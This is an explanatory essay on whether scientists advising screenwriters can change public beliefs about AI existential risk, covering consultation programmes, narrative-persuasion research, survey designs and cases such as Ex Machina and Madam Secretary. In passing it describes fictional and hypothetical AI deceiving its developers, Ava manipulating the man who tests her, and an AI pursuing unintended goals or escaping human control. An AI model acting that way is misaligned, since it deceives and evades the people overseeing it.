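# Can expert advice on fiction and film measurably change what the public believes about AI risk?

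## What experts do for films, and what counts as a change in belief

Expert consultation is the advice that scientists, officials or campaigners give to the makers of a film, series or game, usually free of charge and while the script is still being written. Filmmakers have used science consultants for about a century, including on *A Blind Bargain* (1922) and *The Lost World* (1925). Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now hope that consultation will make films more accurate and leave audiences better informed about their largest worry, AI existential risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Whether it does is an empirical question, and many things have to go right for an expert's advice to change a viewer's opinion.

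In the United States, a screenwriter with a scientific question can call the Science and Entertainment Exchange, which the National Academy of Sciences runs to connect the film industry with scientists. In WHYY's radio report *Science can make blockbuster movies better*, the Exchange's director, Rick Loverd, describes a common consultation as half an hour on the phone between a theoretical physicist and someone working on a time-travel film. According to the Exchange's *Technical Consulting* page, staff only make the connection, and the experts are volunteers, though some later become paid consultants. The writer then decides whether to use the expert's advice.

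Besides checking facts, advisers coach actors, shape how things look on screen and help to create dramatic situations. *Scientists and scientific organizations can become involved in media production*, an overview for science educators, attributes these findings to David Kirby, who interviewed scientists and filmmakers for a 2011 book. Advisers rarely have the final say over a script. The Exchange's staff tell writers that its scientists are not there to police anyone, although Manhattan Project scientists could veto any part of the script of *The Beginning or the End* (1947), a film about the atomic bomb.

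### The chain from advice to belief

For expert advice to change what the public believes about AI, it has to alter the script, and the altered script has to reach the screen. Enough people have to watch it, some of them have to change a belief because of it, and the change has to last. The new belief then has a practical effect only if it influences a decision, such as a vote, a donation or a minister's choice about a law.

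Whether advice changes a script depends heavily on when the writer asks for it. Ian Lipkin, a Columbia University virus expert, told Bradford for *The Guardians of Science in Sci-Fi Movies* that he helped the screenwriter Scott Burns choose the virus for the pandemic film *Contagion* (2011) and then read drafts for about a year. James Dahlman, a biomedical engineer, joined *Rampage* (2018), a film about gene-edited monsters, after the script was finished. The producers checked their explanation of gene editing with him in a few short conversations, and he taught the actors to use a pipette. Lipkin considers his experience on *Contagion* unusual.

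For AI, the fullest account comes from Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who advised on *Ex Machina*, a 2015 thriller in which a young programmer tests whether a robot is conscious. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), Shanahan recalled that the writer and director, Alex Garland, emailed him after reading his book on consciousness, when the script was already 95 per cent done. Garland confirmed to Scientific American that Shanahan and a couple of other people had received the script for vetting. In *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, Shanahan said the result was "a few tiny changes to the script". He credits his earlier book with the real influence. He later spoke about AI at screenings and in interviews, which may have been worth doing but is separate from advising on a script, so an AI safety group that paid for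 the script advice alone would have got very little for its money.

The change also has to involve the idea that the expert cares about. Lipkin noticed that a character in *Contagion* injected herself with a vaccine through her tights, and the crew brought the actor back to roll them down and swab her leg. That made the scene more accurate without teaching anyone how epidemics spread. When the writers of the television series *Agent Carter* met the physicist Clifford Johnson, who is black, they wrote their physicist as a black man. This affected the public image of scientists, which was one of the Exchange's aims, but didn't teach anybody physics. A campaigner on AI risk has a harder task, because they need to change what the machine does in the story and why.

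Even then the idea may not reach the screen. Garland's script for *Ex Machina* ended with a shot from Ava's point of view as she talks to a helicopter pilot, with waveforms and facial recognition data crossing the screen, to show that she perceives the world in an utterly alien way. Shanahan saw a rough version of the effect in an early cut, but the filmmakers decided it did not work and removed it, so audiences see only a woman speaking to a pilot. The shot would have shown viewers that a machine can behave like a person without being anything like one inside. It was the director's own idea, and an adviser has less power to keep an idea in a film. John Thickstun, a computer scientist who wrote a scene with the filmmaker Sophie Barthes at a Stanford workshop on AI stories, said in Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025) that the exercise made him realize how easily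 drama takes precedence over accuracy. He added that intelligence is hard to film because it has no visual form.

Researchers on health campaigns have studied the later links for decades. The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into twelve steps, beginning with exposure and attention, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. Some of the audience drops out at each step, so the planners of a US campaign to get children exercising concluded, in *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, that only high levels of exposure produce measurable effects in a population. Guidelines for anti-smoking campaigns call for messages to reach at least 75 per cent of the target audience every quarter, according to *Youth's Awareness of and Reactions to The Real Cost*, a study of an American anti-tobacco campaign. Few films reach 75 per cent of a country's population even once.

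The losses at each step add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 per cent of a country's adults see a film, half of those take in its point about AI, a tenth of that half change their minds, and half of those who do still hold the new belief a year later. That leaves 0.25 per cent of adults, or one in four hundred, though so small a share could matter more if it included a head of government.

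### Awareness, belief, attitude and behaviour

Changing public opinion on AI can mean any of four things. The first is awareness, which is whether a subject comes to mind unprompted. A person is aware of AI risk in this sense if they answer "AI" when a pollster asks what might threaten humanity without offering a list. Researchers often also measure recognition, or prompted awareness, because most people recognise more than they can recall. The survey behind *ParticipACTION*, a study of a Canadian exercise campaign, measured the two separately. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, was talking about this level when he described a "massive awareness gap with the public" to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

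A belief is something a person holds to be true, such as "AI could deceive its developers". An attitude is a person's support for or opposition to something, such as slowing AI development. Behaviour is what a person does, such as writing to a legislator to ask for a law on AI.

Beliefs about AI risk and views on AI policy can easily vary independently. Someone can believe that AI could deceive its developers and still want development to speed up, because they expect engineers to fix the fault or a rival country to get there first otherwise. Someone else can favour a slowdown because they worry about jobs, and have no view on deception. A poll that finds growing support for regulation therefore does not show what people think the danger is. A film can also change viewers' beliefs about AI risk without making them better informed, for example by convincing them that the threat is a vengeful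 humanoid robot.

Campaign researchers often arrange the four in a "hierarchy of effects" that runs from awareness through knowledge and attitude to behaviour. *Does antibiotic awareness campaigns exposure decrease intention to demand antibiotic treatment?*, a study of Australian parents, describes each step as harder to achieve than the last, with only a small share of the public acting differently even after a campaign has reached them. The later effects are also harder to detect, so some reviewers cited in *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity* argue that evaluators should look at the early ones. For AI risk, this makes it tempting to report success on awareness, which is comparatively easy to raise, when the advice was meant to correct a belief.

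### Transportation and cultivation

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by a story rather than an explicit argument. Researchers explain it in two main ways.

Transportation, a concept that the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed around 2000, is the state of being absorbed in a story. Unlike someone looking for holes in an opinion column, a person absorbed in a film has little attention to spare for arguing back, feels what the characters feel, and may come away believing the plot's assumptions. In *Ex Machina*, viewers follow Caleb, gradually come to treat Ava as a fellow creature, and learn only at the end that she has been using him. They experience how an AI might manipulate the people who test it, instead of being told about it in a lecture. Researchers usually measure transportation by asking people how mentally and emotionally immersed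 they were.

Cultivation theory holds that media shape people's beliefs through years of exposure to what many programmes have in common, rather than through any single programme. George Gerbner and colleagues proposed it in the 1970s from work on American television, where violence was far more common than in real life. They argued that people who watched a lot of television would come to see the world as more dangerous than it is. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres, including science fiction.

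If films change beliefs mainly through transportation, a single absorbing film with the right idea at the centre of its plot could shift its audience's views, and half an hour on the phone with the right writer might be worthwhile. If they do so mainly through cultivation, one corrected film adds little to decades of killer robots on screen, and advisers would have to change many productions before viewers' general picture of AI changed.

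### Four ways to study an effect

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to watch a film or something else, then ask both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior interest in AI, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the film, allowing for chance differences between the groups. This is the strongest design for showing cause, but its weakness is the setting. Participants watch because someone has asked or paid them to, and they often see only a clip and answer a few minutes later. Researchers can't tell whether the effect lasted unless they contact participants again.

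A pre-post survey asks the same people the same questions before and after they watch a film, to see whether their answers change. Without a comparison group, it cannot show that the film caused the change, because a news story may have broken in between or the first questionnaire may have set people thinking. Repeating the survey over a longer period can show whether a change persists. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018), in *From awareness to behaviour*, surveyed a group of Australian adults three times over twelve months to test whether a healthy-weight campaign moved them step by step from recognising its message to changing their behaviour.

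Comparing viewers with non-viewers is cheaper because it needs only one survey, and it includes people who chose the film for themselves. But people who choose a film about AI probably thought more about AI than non-viewers did beforehand, and this existing difference, called a selection effect, can be mistaken for an effect of watching. Researchers can adjust only for differences they measured, such as age and education.

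A tracking poll puts one question to a fresh sample of the public at regular intervals. It is the only one of these designs that measures national opinion directly, but it is the weakest at identifying what changed that opinion. The Science & Entertainment Exchange lists *M3GAN*, a horror film about an AI doll, among the titles it has advised on. The film opened in American cinemas in January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A pollster who found Americans more worried about AI that spring could not have separated the film's effect from ChatGPT's. A poll would also be unlikely to detect the effect of the invented film that converted one adult in four hundred, because the result would move by only a quarter of a point, and a sample of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points either way.

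All four designs, as researchers normally use them, measure the effect of a film. An AI safety group needs to know how that effect would have differed without the expert advice. Even if *Ex Machina* changed many minds, Shanahan's tiny corrections would have changed none. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers would have to show some people the advised version of a scene and others the version the writer would have made without it.

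### Percentage points and d

Researchers report the size of an effect in one of two ways. Percentage points suit yes-or-no questions. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 1,000 people to watch a film about a deceptive AI. Afterwards, 46 per cent of the viewers agree that AI could deceive its developers, against 40 per cent of the others. The effect is six percentage points, though a press release might report this as a 15 per cent increase, since 46 is 15 per cent more than 40. Two groups of 500 will differ somewhat by luck alone, so the usual 95 per cent range for the true effect runs from about zero to twelve points. With 2,000 people in each group, it would narrow to between three and nine.

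For answers on a scale, researchers use d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Suppose the participants also rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10. Viewers average 5.5 and non-viewers 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so d = (5.5 − 5.0) / 2.5 = 0.2. Following the psychologist Jacob Cohen, researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the average viewer is more concerned than about 58 per cent of non-viewers, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect, so the two groups overlap almost completely.

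When opinion is evenly split, an effect of d = 0.2 corresponds to a shift of about eight percentage points on a yes or no question, enough to decide most referendums. But if only one adult in ten saw the film, national opinion would shift by less than one point.

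## The case for advising screenwriters on AI risk

People who favour advising screenwriters point first to the size of the audience. Few voters will read a report on AI safety, but millions follow television dramas, often for years. The advice service Hollywood, Health & Society began consulting on the hospital series *The Pitt* in late 2023. The show draws more than 10 million viewers in the United States, according to the Norman Lear Center's *Life and Death in The Pitt*. That is about 4 per cent of the country's adults, and an advocacy group would struggle to buy an hour of so many people's attention.

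Supporters also believe that writers want the help. Kate Folb, who directs Hollywood, Health & Society, told Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works against nuclear weapons, that viewers who notice a mistake lose their connection with the story and may change the channel, so accuracy is in a studio's own interest. Folb says many writers and producers also want to give viewers information that could help them. Rick Loverd of the Science and Entertainment Exchange argues, in Science & Film's *The Science & Entertainment Exchange*, that writers always need inspiration and that a conversation lets them ask follow-up questions. His colleague Ann Merchant looks for consultants who will accept plausibility when strict accuracy would not serve the story. Folb's commercial argument is weaker for AI than for medicine, because most viewers have been inside a hospital and some work in one, but hardly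 any can tell whether a scene in an AI laboratory is wrong.

The advice is also free to the writer and takes the expert only an hour or an afternoon. Even if nineteen calls in twenty change nothing, the twentieth may alter a story that millions of people see. Because this argument relies on rare successes, a list of failures like Shanahan's does not refute it, but its supporters do need to show some successes.

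### The Terminator complaint

The last argument is that films already give the public a misleading picture of AI. Its best-known advocate is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, nuclear weapons and other large-scale threats. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. When people imagine a powerful AI, she says, they think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence.

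The complaint matters because most researchers who worry about AI existential risk fear a very capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and treats people as obstacles, not one that hates them. Someone who has learned from films that a dangerous machine must be angry may conclude from a polite chatbot that there is nothing to worry about.

Isabelle Levent, who led a Stanford workshop on AI stories, extends this criticism from the public to experts. Her *Stories for the Future* argues that *Her*, *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* all set humans against a humanlike machine. She notes that policymakers brought up *The Terminator* while debating autonomous weapons during a disarmament campaign in 2012, and that computer scientists have published papers about building HAL, the computer in *2001*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist who wrote a scene at her workshop,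 told Stanford HAI that *Her* had inspired some recent AI products, and that investors who can't follow a pitch understand it once they have seen the film. These anecdotes show that experts and investors talk about films, but not that a film changed a decision.

Writers could respond to this complaint by replacing the angry robot with a more realistic danger, or with a future in which AI turns out well. The Future of Life Institute has put much of its storytelling effort into the hopeful version. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* argues that warnings of dystopia are plentiful and positive visions scarce, and that the optimism of *Star Trek* in the 1960s inspired real innovation. Javorsky's own reason is that nobody can steer towards a good future without first imagining one. She may be right, but a hopeful story does little to correct the misconception she describes, because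 viewers can come away with a more cheerful picture of AI and still not know how a machine without malice could be dangerous.

### Three programmes and the people who pay for them

Three American programmes already give advisers on AI a route into Hollywood. The broadest is the Science and Entertainment Exchange. It began after Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had consulted on *Minority Report*, persuaded Merchant that scientists and filmmakers should talk regularly. The producer Janet Zucker and her husband Jerry, who directed *Ghost*, then took the idea to the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The Exchange opened in late 2008 and has arranged more than 4,000 consultations. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports science and its public understanding, was one of its first funders and later increased its support.

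The Exchange's stated aims are to improve attitudes to science, make scientist characters richer and encourage more stories grounded in real research. They don't include warning the public about a particular technology, so a campaigner on AI risk would be using the Exchange for their own purpose. Its staff also sign many non-disclosure agreements, so while a project is in production, outsiders rarely learn what an adviser suggested.

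Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme of the University of Southern California's Norman Lear Center, comes closer to what AI safety groups want, because its staff hope to change what viewers know and do. Besides matching writers with experts, they write tip sheets, run panels and field trips, and give annual Sentinel Awards for storylines that inform viewers. Hollywood, Health & Society (2024) reports more than 4,800 inquiries and 2,600 aired storylines. The storyline count includes any storyline for which the programme supplied information or an expert, whether the advice changed the plot or only confirmed the name of a drug.

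Grants pay for the whole programme. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was long the main funder, and gave between $300,000 and $500,000 a year while the Affordable Care Act was expanding health insurance, according to KFF Health News' *In Onscreen Dramas, Health Experts Inject A Dose Of Reality*. Other funders have included the Gates Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft and the Future of Life Institute. As the range of funders has grown, the programme's subjects have broadened from cancer and HIV to nuclear proliferation and AI, which suggests that a new funder can put a new subject in front of writers.

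The Sloan Foundation's film programme works differently, since it pays filmmakers directly. It has run since 1996, has six leading film schools among its partners, and gives awards for screenplays and productions about science. SFFILM's *2026 Honorees of the Sloan Science in Cinema Initiative* puts the total at more than 850 projects. SFFILM, a San Francisco film organisation that hands out some of the money, pairs writers with science advisers while they are still working on the screenplay. Sloan spends more than a telephone service does. One three-year grant to Columbia University's film programme was $441,393, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Columbia University* (2025).

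The Sloan Foundation gave its 2025 Student Grand Jury Prize to a script about AI, *God Makers* by Quinn Spicker, according to Science & Film's *2025 Sloan Student Prize Winners Announced*. The script dramatises the conflict between the researcher Helen Toner and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, over control of the company. SFFILM's Sloan awards exclude science fiction, defined in its *Sloan Science in Filmmaker Fellowship* rules as anything that goes beyond today's scientific capabilities. A film about a machine that escapes human control would therefore have a harder time getting Sloan money.

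### What the programmes have done on AI

The Future of Life Institute gave Hollywood, Health & Society $170,000, and its *University of Southern California* (2023) lists three purposes for the grant: educating people about the risks of nuclear weapons, educating them about irresponsible uses of AI such as autonomous weapons, and encouraging positive visions of a future with responsible AI. At the CDC's rate, the grant would have paid for four to seven months. Only the second purpose concerns the dangers of AI, and its example, weapons that choose their own targets, is a danger that comes from how armies use machines. The description does not mention loss of control over an advanced AI.

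The partnership's first public event on the subject was a panel in Los Angeles in June 2022, described in Hollywood, Health & Society's *Slaughterbots to Utopias*. Javorsky and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, joined the television writers Keith Eisner and Naren Shankar to discuss autonomous weapons and how dramas portray them. The moderator brought up a recent example. Axon, the maker of the Taser, had promoted a drone that would stun school shooters, and nine of the twelve members of its ethics board had resigned in protest. A screenwriter could use that dispute as the plot of a story about AI without a robot villain.

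The two organisations had opened the BlueSky scriptwriting contest two weeks earlier with the Writers Guild of America East. It asked for television pilots set in a future worth living in, where society is peaceful and fair and uses AI for everyone's benefit. Five finalists would each receive $7,500, a mentor and expert consultations for their revisions, and one of them would win a further $20,000 (Hollywood, Health & Society, *Call for Script Entries That Envision a Better Future*, 2022). The contest drew nearly 100 entries. Oriana Schwindt won with *Merryville*, a murder mystery set in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and prosperity for 50 years (Hollywood, Health & Society, 2023). She called herself "an inveterate doomer" and credited her mentor, the veteran producer Neal Baer, with crucial suggestions.

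The contest shows that $57,500 in prizes can get dozens of writers to imagine a good future with AI, and that at least one experienced producer will help them. It produced pilot scripts and may have helped the writers' careers, but any effect on the public would have to come after someone films the scripts. The organizers also didn't ask for stories about risk.

At Stanford in the summer of 2024, Levent and the screenwriting lecturer Adam Tobin tried something closer to collaboration. They brought together eleven filmmakers and AI researchers for a day and a half and paired them off. In a single afternoon, each pair took one of the researcher's papers, listed its direct and indirect consequences for society, built a world around one consequence and wrote a scene set there. Thickstun's paper was about watermarking, or hiding a signal in AI-generated text so that investigators can later identify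 it. He and the filmmaker Sophie Barthes turned it into a comedy about watermark auditors. The method answers the objection that advisers arrive too late, because the pairs develop the plot from the science.

The organisers also barred scenes about AI as a person or AI as a threat. This kept out clichés, but it also ruled out AI existential risk. Thickstun arrived hoping for more positive stories about technology, until another participant remarked that hopeful stories can make their writers look like shills for the companies that build it. He came to think that forcing hope into a story where it doesn't fit produces propaganda. Barthes said she wanted truthful stories more than hopeful ones, and truthfulness is the more useful standard for anyone who wants the public better informed.

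Plausible Studios is a collective of writers with backgrounds in machine learning, forecasting, policy and journalism. Its members write their own film and television stories about AI and also work as paid consultants on other productions. A writer who understands the subject does not need to be persuaded to keep the science in a script. The group's home page does not yet list a finished film or series.

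Funding for AI stories has grown in 2026, and most of it goes to optimistic ones. In May the Future of Life Institute announced $250,000 to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. Romain Vakilitabar leads the project, which is described in the institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026). Of the schemes so far, its purpose is closest to advising writers on AI risk. The institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) was a contest for creative work on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with a first prize of $20,000. It drew more than 180 entries, but it sought educational materials of any kind and was not aimed at screenwriters.

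Two months before the institute's announcement, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched a prize fourteen times as large. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, reported that Google and the talent company Range Media Partners were backing the Future Vision XPRIZE, which asks for three-minute trailers or short films that show positive visions of the future. Five finalists receive $100,000 each, and the winner gets $2.5 million to make a full-length film. Google and Range had earlier announced a programme to commission short films about people and AI.

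Diamandis also objects to *The Terminator*, and to *Ex Machina*, because he thinks such films frighten people away from technology. Javorsky objects that they make people afraid of the wrong thing. The two complaints sound alike, and BlueSky and the XPRIZE ended up asking writers for much the same script. An AI safety group that pays for hopeful fiction is therefore competing with a company that sells AI and has far more money to spend. Few people are paying writers to convey the group's particular message, that the danger is real but looks different from the films.

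### *Madam Secretary*

The clearest success story is *Madam Secretary*, a CBS drama about a secretary of state who becomes president, which made the case against autonomous weapons in prime time. In June 2019 its writers invited Mary Wareham and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch to visit them. The organization had campaigned for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2012. The episode "Killer Robots" aired on 20 October that year.

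In an episode of *Madam Secretary*, tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt down and kill people, and President McCord has to decide whether to use autonomous weapons against the mastermind of an attack on the United Nations. After arguing with her advisers about law, ethics and who would be responsible for a mistake, she sends Navy SEALs instead. She then uses the crisis to persuade China and Russia to join the United States in a ban, and tells the nation that survival depends on "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners use. Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’ Debate Hits the Small Screen* (2019) welcomed the episode and noted where it departed from reality. China supported a ban only on using such weapons, and two months earlier the United States and Russia had helped to block negotiations on a treaty.

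The episode is close to ideal for a campaigner. Its machines have no malice, it raises the questions that lawyers and diplomats argue about, and its heroine reaches the campaign's conclusion. It is less clear how much of this came from the June meeting, since the writers may have chosen the subject before they sent the invitation. Eisner, who wrote the episode, received a Sentinel Award for it in 2020 and sat on the "Slaughterbots" panel two years later, so contact between writers and campaigners continued after the broadcast.

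The effect of "Killer Robots" on viewers' beliefs is unknown. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Hollywood, Health & Society reports measuring those beliefs before or after it.

An earlier episode of the same series offers a partial substitute, because experts advised on it and researchers did survey its viewers. Hollywood, Health & Society's *Madam Secretary, Nuclear Threats and International Security* lists the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, the Princeton physicist Zia Mian and Joe Cirincione, then president of Ploughshares Fund, among the people who briefed the writers. Cirincione and the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, among others, took the showrunners through what would happen if the White House believed that missiles were on their way. "Night Watch", the fourth-season finale, aired in May 2018 and follows that scenario until the president nearly retaliates against an attack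 that turns out to be a false alarm. McCord later recites the experts' central point, the timetable for a launch decision, which leaves the president five minutes.

In *Nightwatch*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, Kim (2020) analysed a survey that Hollywood, Health & Society ran around the broadcast. The survey asked 295 regular viewers of the series the same questions a few days before the finale and again up to nine days after it. By then, 180 had watched the episode and 115 had not. Because all of them had said they were likely to see it within a month, the two groups were more alike than viewers and non-viewers usually are. However, participants were not randomly assigned to watch, and those who had seen the episode were older and less educated. Kim adjusted for both differences.

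Two questions tested knowledge: what "hair-trigger alert" means, and whether anyone can turn a missile around after launch. People who saw the episode gained about one extra correct answer for every six people, compared with those who had not, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). More liberal and dovish viewers gained about two extra correct answers for every five people, while more conservative and hawkish viewers showed no measurable gain.

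Kim found no detectable change in support for anti-nuclear policies, in the belief that people can reduce the risk, or in willingness to act. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest shift in attitudes. The estimated change in policy support was 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. The episode's hashtag spent two hours among the ten most popular topics on Twitter, but this is weak evidence of public engagement with nuclear risk, because most of the tweets Kim analysed praised the show and its characters.

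A stronger experiment used a different episode of the series, about climate change. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports a randomised trial that surveyed 1,014 participants before viewing, immediately afterwards, after three to five days and after seven to ten days. Watching the episode increased belief in climate change and support for action on it. These gains shrank over time, but many remained at the last survey. In *Small Screen, Big Impact*, Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues report greater worry about climate change after an episode in which a typhoon forces the evacuation of Nauru, and say that many of the shifts lasted two weeks. This may well be the same trial or a closely related one, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

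The trial is good evidence that one hour of *Madam Secretary* could shift attitudes for at least a week, on a subject most Americans already had opinions about. It is not evidence about the value of expert advice, because Hollywood, Health & Society names no climate specialist among the people who briefed the show.

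## The case that advising screenwriters changes little or does harm

The climate episode of *Madam Secretary* suggests that a good drama may not need expert help to persuade people. Those who doubt that advisers add much include AI developers, campaigners who want governments to regulate AI, and a scholar who interviewed film consultants. Their reasons differ, and some conflict.

### Accurate and inaccurate science look alike on screen

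David Kirby, who studies how films portray science, thinks advisers are wrong to focus on correcting facts. He objects to the deficit model, the assumption many scientists make that the public lacks facts and that films with more correct facts would leave it better informed. In *Scientists on the set* (2003), he argues that a film makes everything in it look natural. Viewers see a real virus and an invented one presented in the same way, so they can't tell which details came from a consultant and which a designer made up. Studios add to the confusion when they mention their scientific advisers in publicity, because this suggests that the whole film is accurate.

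One argument is that an adviser could make a film more misleading. If an AI researcher persuades a director to use real equipment and the right jargon, but the plot is still about a robot that hates people, the accurate details give the audience more reason to think such a robot is realistic.

Kirby drew on his own and published interviews with consultants. In his examples, filmmakers readily took advice on how scientists look and talk. Dustin Hoffman, who played an epidemiologist in *Outbreak* (1995), studied the gestures of the virus expert Donald Francis and told an assistant to write them down. Filmmakers also corrected plain errors. Chris Luchini of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory noticed that the script of *Deep Impact* (1998) made its comet denser than uranium, and the filmmakers fixed it. After scientists complained, the filmmakers also cut an eccentric astronomer who ran around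 an observatory naked.

Films were sometimes inaccurate even when filmmakers welcomed expert advice. Ron Rogge, a laboratory technician, equipped the genetics laboratory in *Jurassic Park* (1993) so convincingly that geneticists praised it. But he had picked the most expensive equipment and whatever looked nicest, which few real laboratories could have afforded.

Advisers tended to lose when accuracy would have made a scene dull or a star unattractive. Tom Kuiper of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted the alien signal in *Contact* (1997) to be close to a pure tone. The sound designers found that boring and used a noise that he compared to a giant munching corn flakes. At a planning meeting for *Outbreak*, the consultant Donna Cline explained that the film's disease causes red eyes and skin lesions. The director asked whether it could look "even kind of beautiful", because his leading actress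 had to catch it, and Cline conceded that she could look flushed.

Cline did better later in the same meeting. An executive producer wanted to contrast healthy tissue with a "villainous, evil, writhing virus", Cline told him that viruses can't move, and the filmmakers accepted this. An adviser who says that a dangerous AI needn't be malicious makes a similar correction, but one that is harder to accommodate, because an AI without hatred needs a new motive and probably a new plot, while a virus that can't move can still kill just as many characters. *Outbreak* does at least show that a film can frighten people with a killer that has no intentions.

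Kirby also found that consultants have more influence where scientists disagree. The *Tyrannosaurus* in *Jurassic Park III* (2001) is a scavenger because the film's consultant, the palaeontologist Jack Horner, believed the species was one, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Researchers also disagree about AI existential risk, so a campaigner might get their own view on screen more easily than a physicist could get an equation corrected. But the audience would see only that view, and would be better informed only if the campaigner was right.

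NASA has more to bargain with than some advisers because it can lend a production its buildings, scientists and logo. It declined to work on *Red Planet* (2000) because one astronaut shoots another in the script, yet it approved *Mission to Mars* (2000), which features the "face on Mars" that the agency has repeatedly denied. In both decisions, NASA was protecting its image more than the facts. An AI safety group has little that a studio needs, so its refusal to help would barely affect the film.

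Kirby himself gives the best reply to his objection. He still wants scientists on film sets. He thinks that a film's tone and context affect attitudes to science more than its accuracy does, and that consultants can improve tone and context by getting rid of mad scientists and conveying the excitement of research. An adviser on AI could likewise ignore the code on the screens and argue about the machine's goals and who decided to switch it on. Supporters of advising can add that if viewers accept whatever a film presents as natural, they should accept a true idea as readily as a false one.

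Kirby studied how people make films and did not test audiences. His evidence about attitudes comes from surveys such as George Gerbner's, in which heavy television viewers had less confidence in scientists. A selection effect could explain that result. He acknowledged that the evidence available in 2003 did not show that fiction shapes public opinion.

### Studios and audiences can overrule everyone

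The consultants Kirby describes lost arguments about a noise and a rash. A company can also decide not to release a film, as happened in 2026 to Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*. It dramatises the days in 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back, which are also the subject of *God Makers*, the script that won the Sloan Foundation's student prize. Andrew Garfield plays Altman, in what TheWrap called a reportedly caustic portrayal. Amazon MGM Studios developed the film for $40 million and planned to release it in early 2027.

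Amazon dropped *Artificial* in June 2026, when the film was nearly complete and a few months after the company had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI (Coyle, 2026, *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*). The only reason Amazon gave was that another studio would serve the film better, and it denied that the subject or tone had played any part. Netflix and Focus Features then turned the film down too. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, a review from the New York Film Festival, states that Amazon acted because of its ties to OpenAI, but gives no source. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it.

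If the suspicion is right, the danger is greater for stories about AI than for stories about medicine. No company promotes cancer, so a network that airs an accurate cancer storyline offends no business partner. But some companies that finance and distribute films, including Amazon, also invest in AI or sell it. Scientific advice on the script would not remove that conflict of interest.

Supporters can answer that *Artificial* still found a distributor. Neon, the independent distributor of *Parasite* and *Anora*, bought the worldwide rights after a bidding process that same month. The film premiered at the New York festival, where Bogen called it the most sought-after screening in the city that week. It opens in American cinemas on Christmas Day 2026 and in Britain and Ireland on 22 January, according to Hibbs (2026), in *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release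 date*. *The Substance*, a horror film that Universal dropped, is an encouraging precedent, since it went on to take $77.3 million worldwide with the smaller distributor Mubi. *Artificial* is also unusually awkward to release because it portrays a living executive and a real company. A story about an invented laboratory would give a studio less reason to worry.

Bogen's review suggests that the film contains an idea campaigners would like the public to see. It treats AI as an extension of its makers' ambition, without hesitation or compassion, and its hero is Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who struggles almost alone to stop a dangerous technology. The threat comes from people in a hurry rather than from a vengeful robot. Nobody has reported that an outside expert suggested this idea.

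Audiences may not come even when a studio releases the film. Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, about Facebook, took $5.5 million on its opening in October 2026, a quarter of what *The Social Network* took on its opening in 2010 (Fuster, *Logged Out*, 2026). At about $12 a ticket, that is fewer than half a million people, or under 0.2 per cent of American adults. Advisers might sensibly prefer television series already on air, such as *The Pitt*, whose viewers come for the characters and will watch whatever storyline appears that week.

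### The AI industry's objection

Some AI developers think films have already frightened people too much. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, wrote *Why Hollywood Worries About AI* after speaking on a panel at the Sundance Film Festival. He wrote that Hollywood's hostility to AI will produce many more "Terminator-like movies" that make the technology look more dangerous than helpful, "and this hurts beneficial AI adoption". A thriller would do real harm if it put a patient off a diagnostic tool that would have caught their illness.

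Ng offers no evidence that films have slowed adoption, and he makes the remark in one sentence of a letter that is mostly about other things. He attributes the hostility to disputes over copyright, fear for jobs, and AI leaders who describe their technology as an unstoppable force, none of which comes from watching films. If the wider public has the same grievances, films that portray AI more favorably would do little to remove them.

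The two camps agree about the films themselves more than they might expect. At a Caltech event where researchers discussed clips from *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2*, the computer scientist Yisong Yue called many of the details of how AI kills people on screen "completely ludicrous", according to Caltech's *From Sci-Fi to Sci-Fact*. He also accepted that AI could do a lot of harm, though not in the way the films show. A developer can cite the first remark to argue for fewer frightening films, and a supporter of advising can cite the second to argue for more accurate ones.

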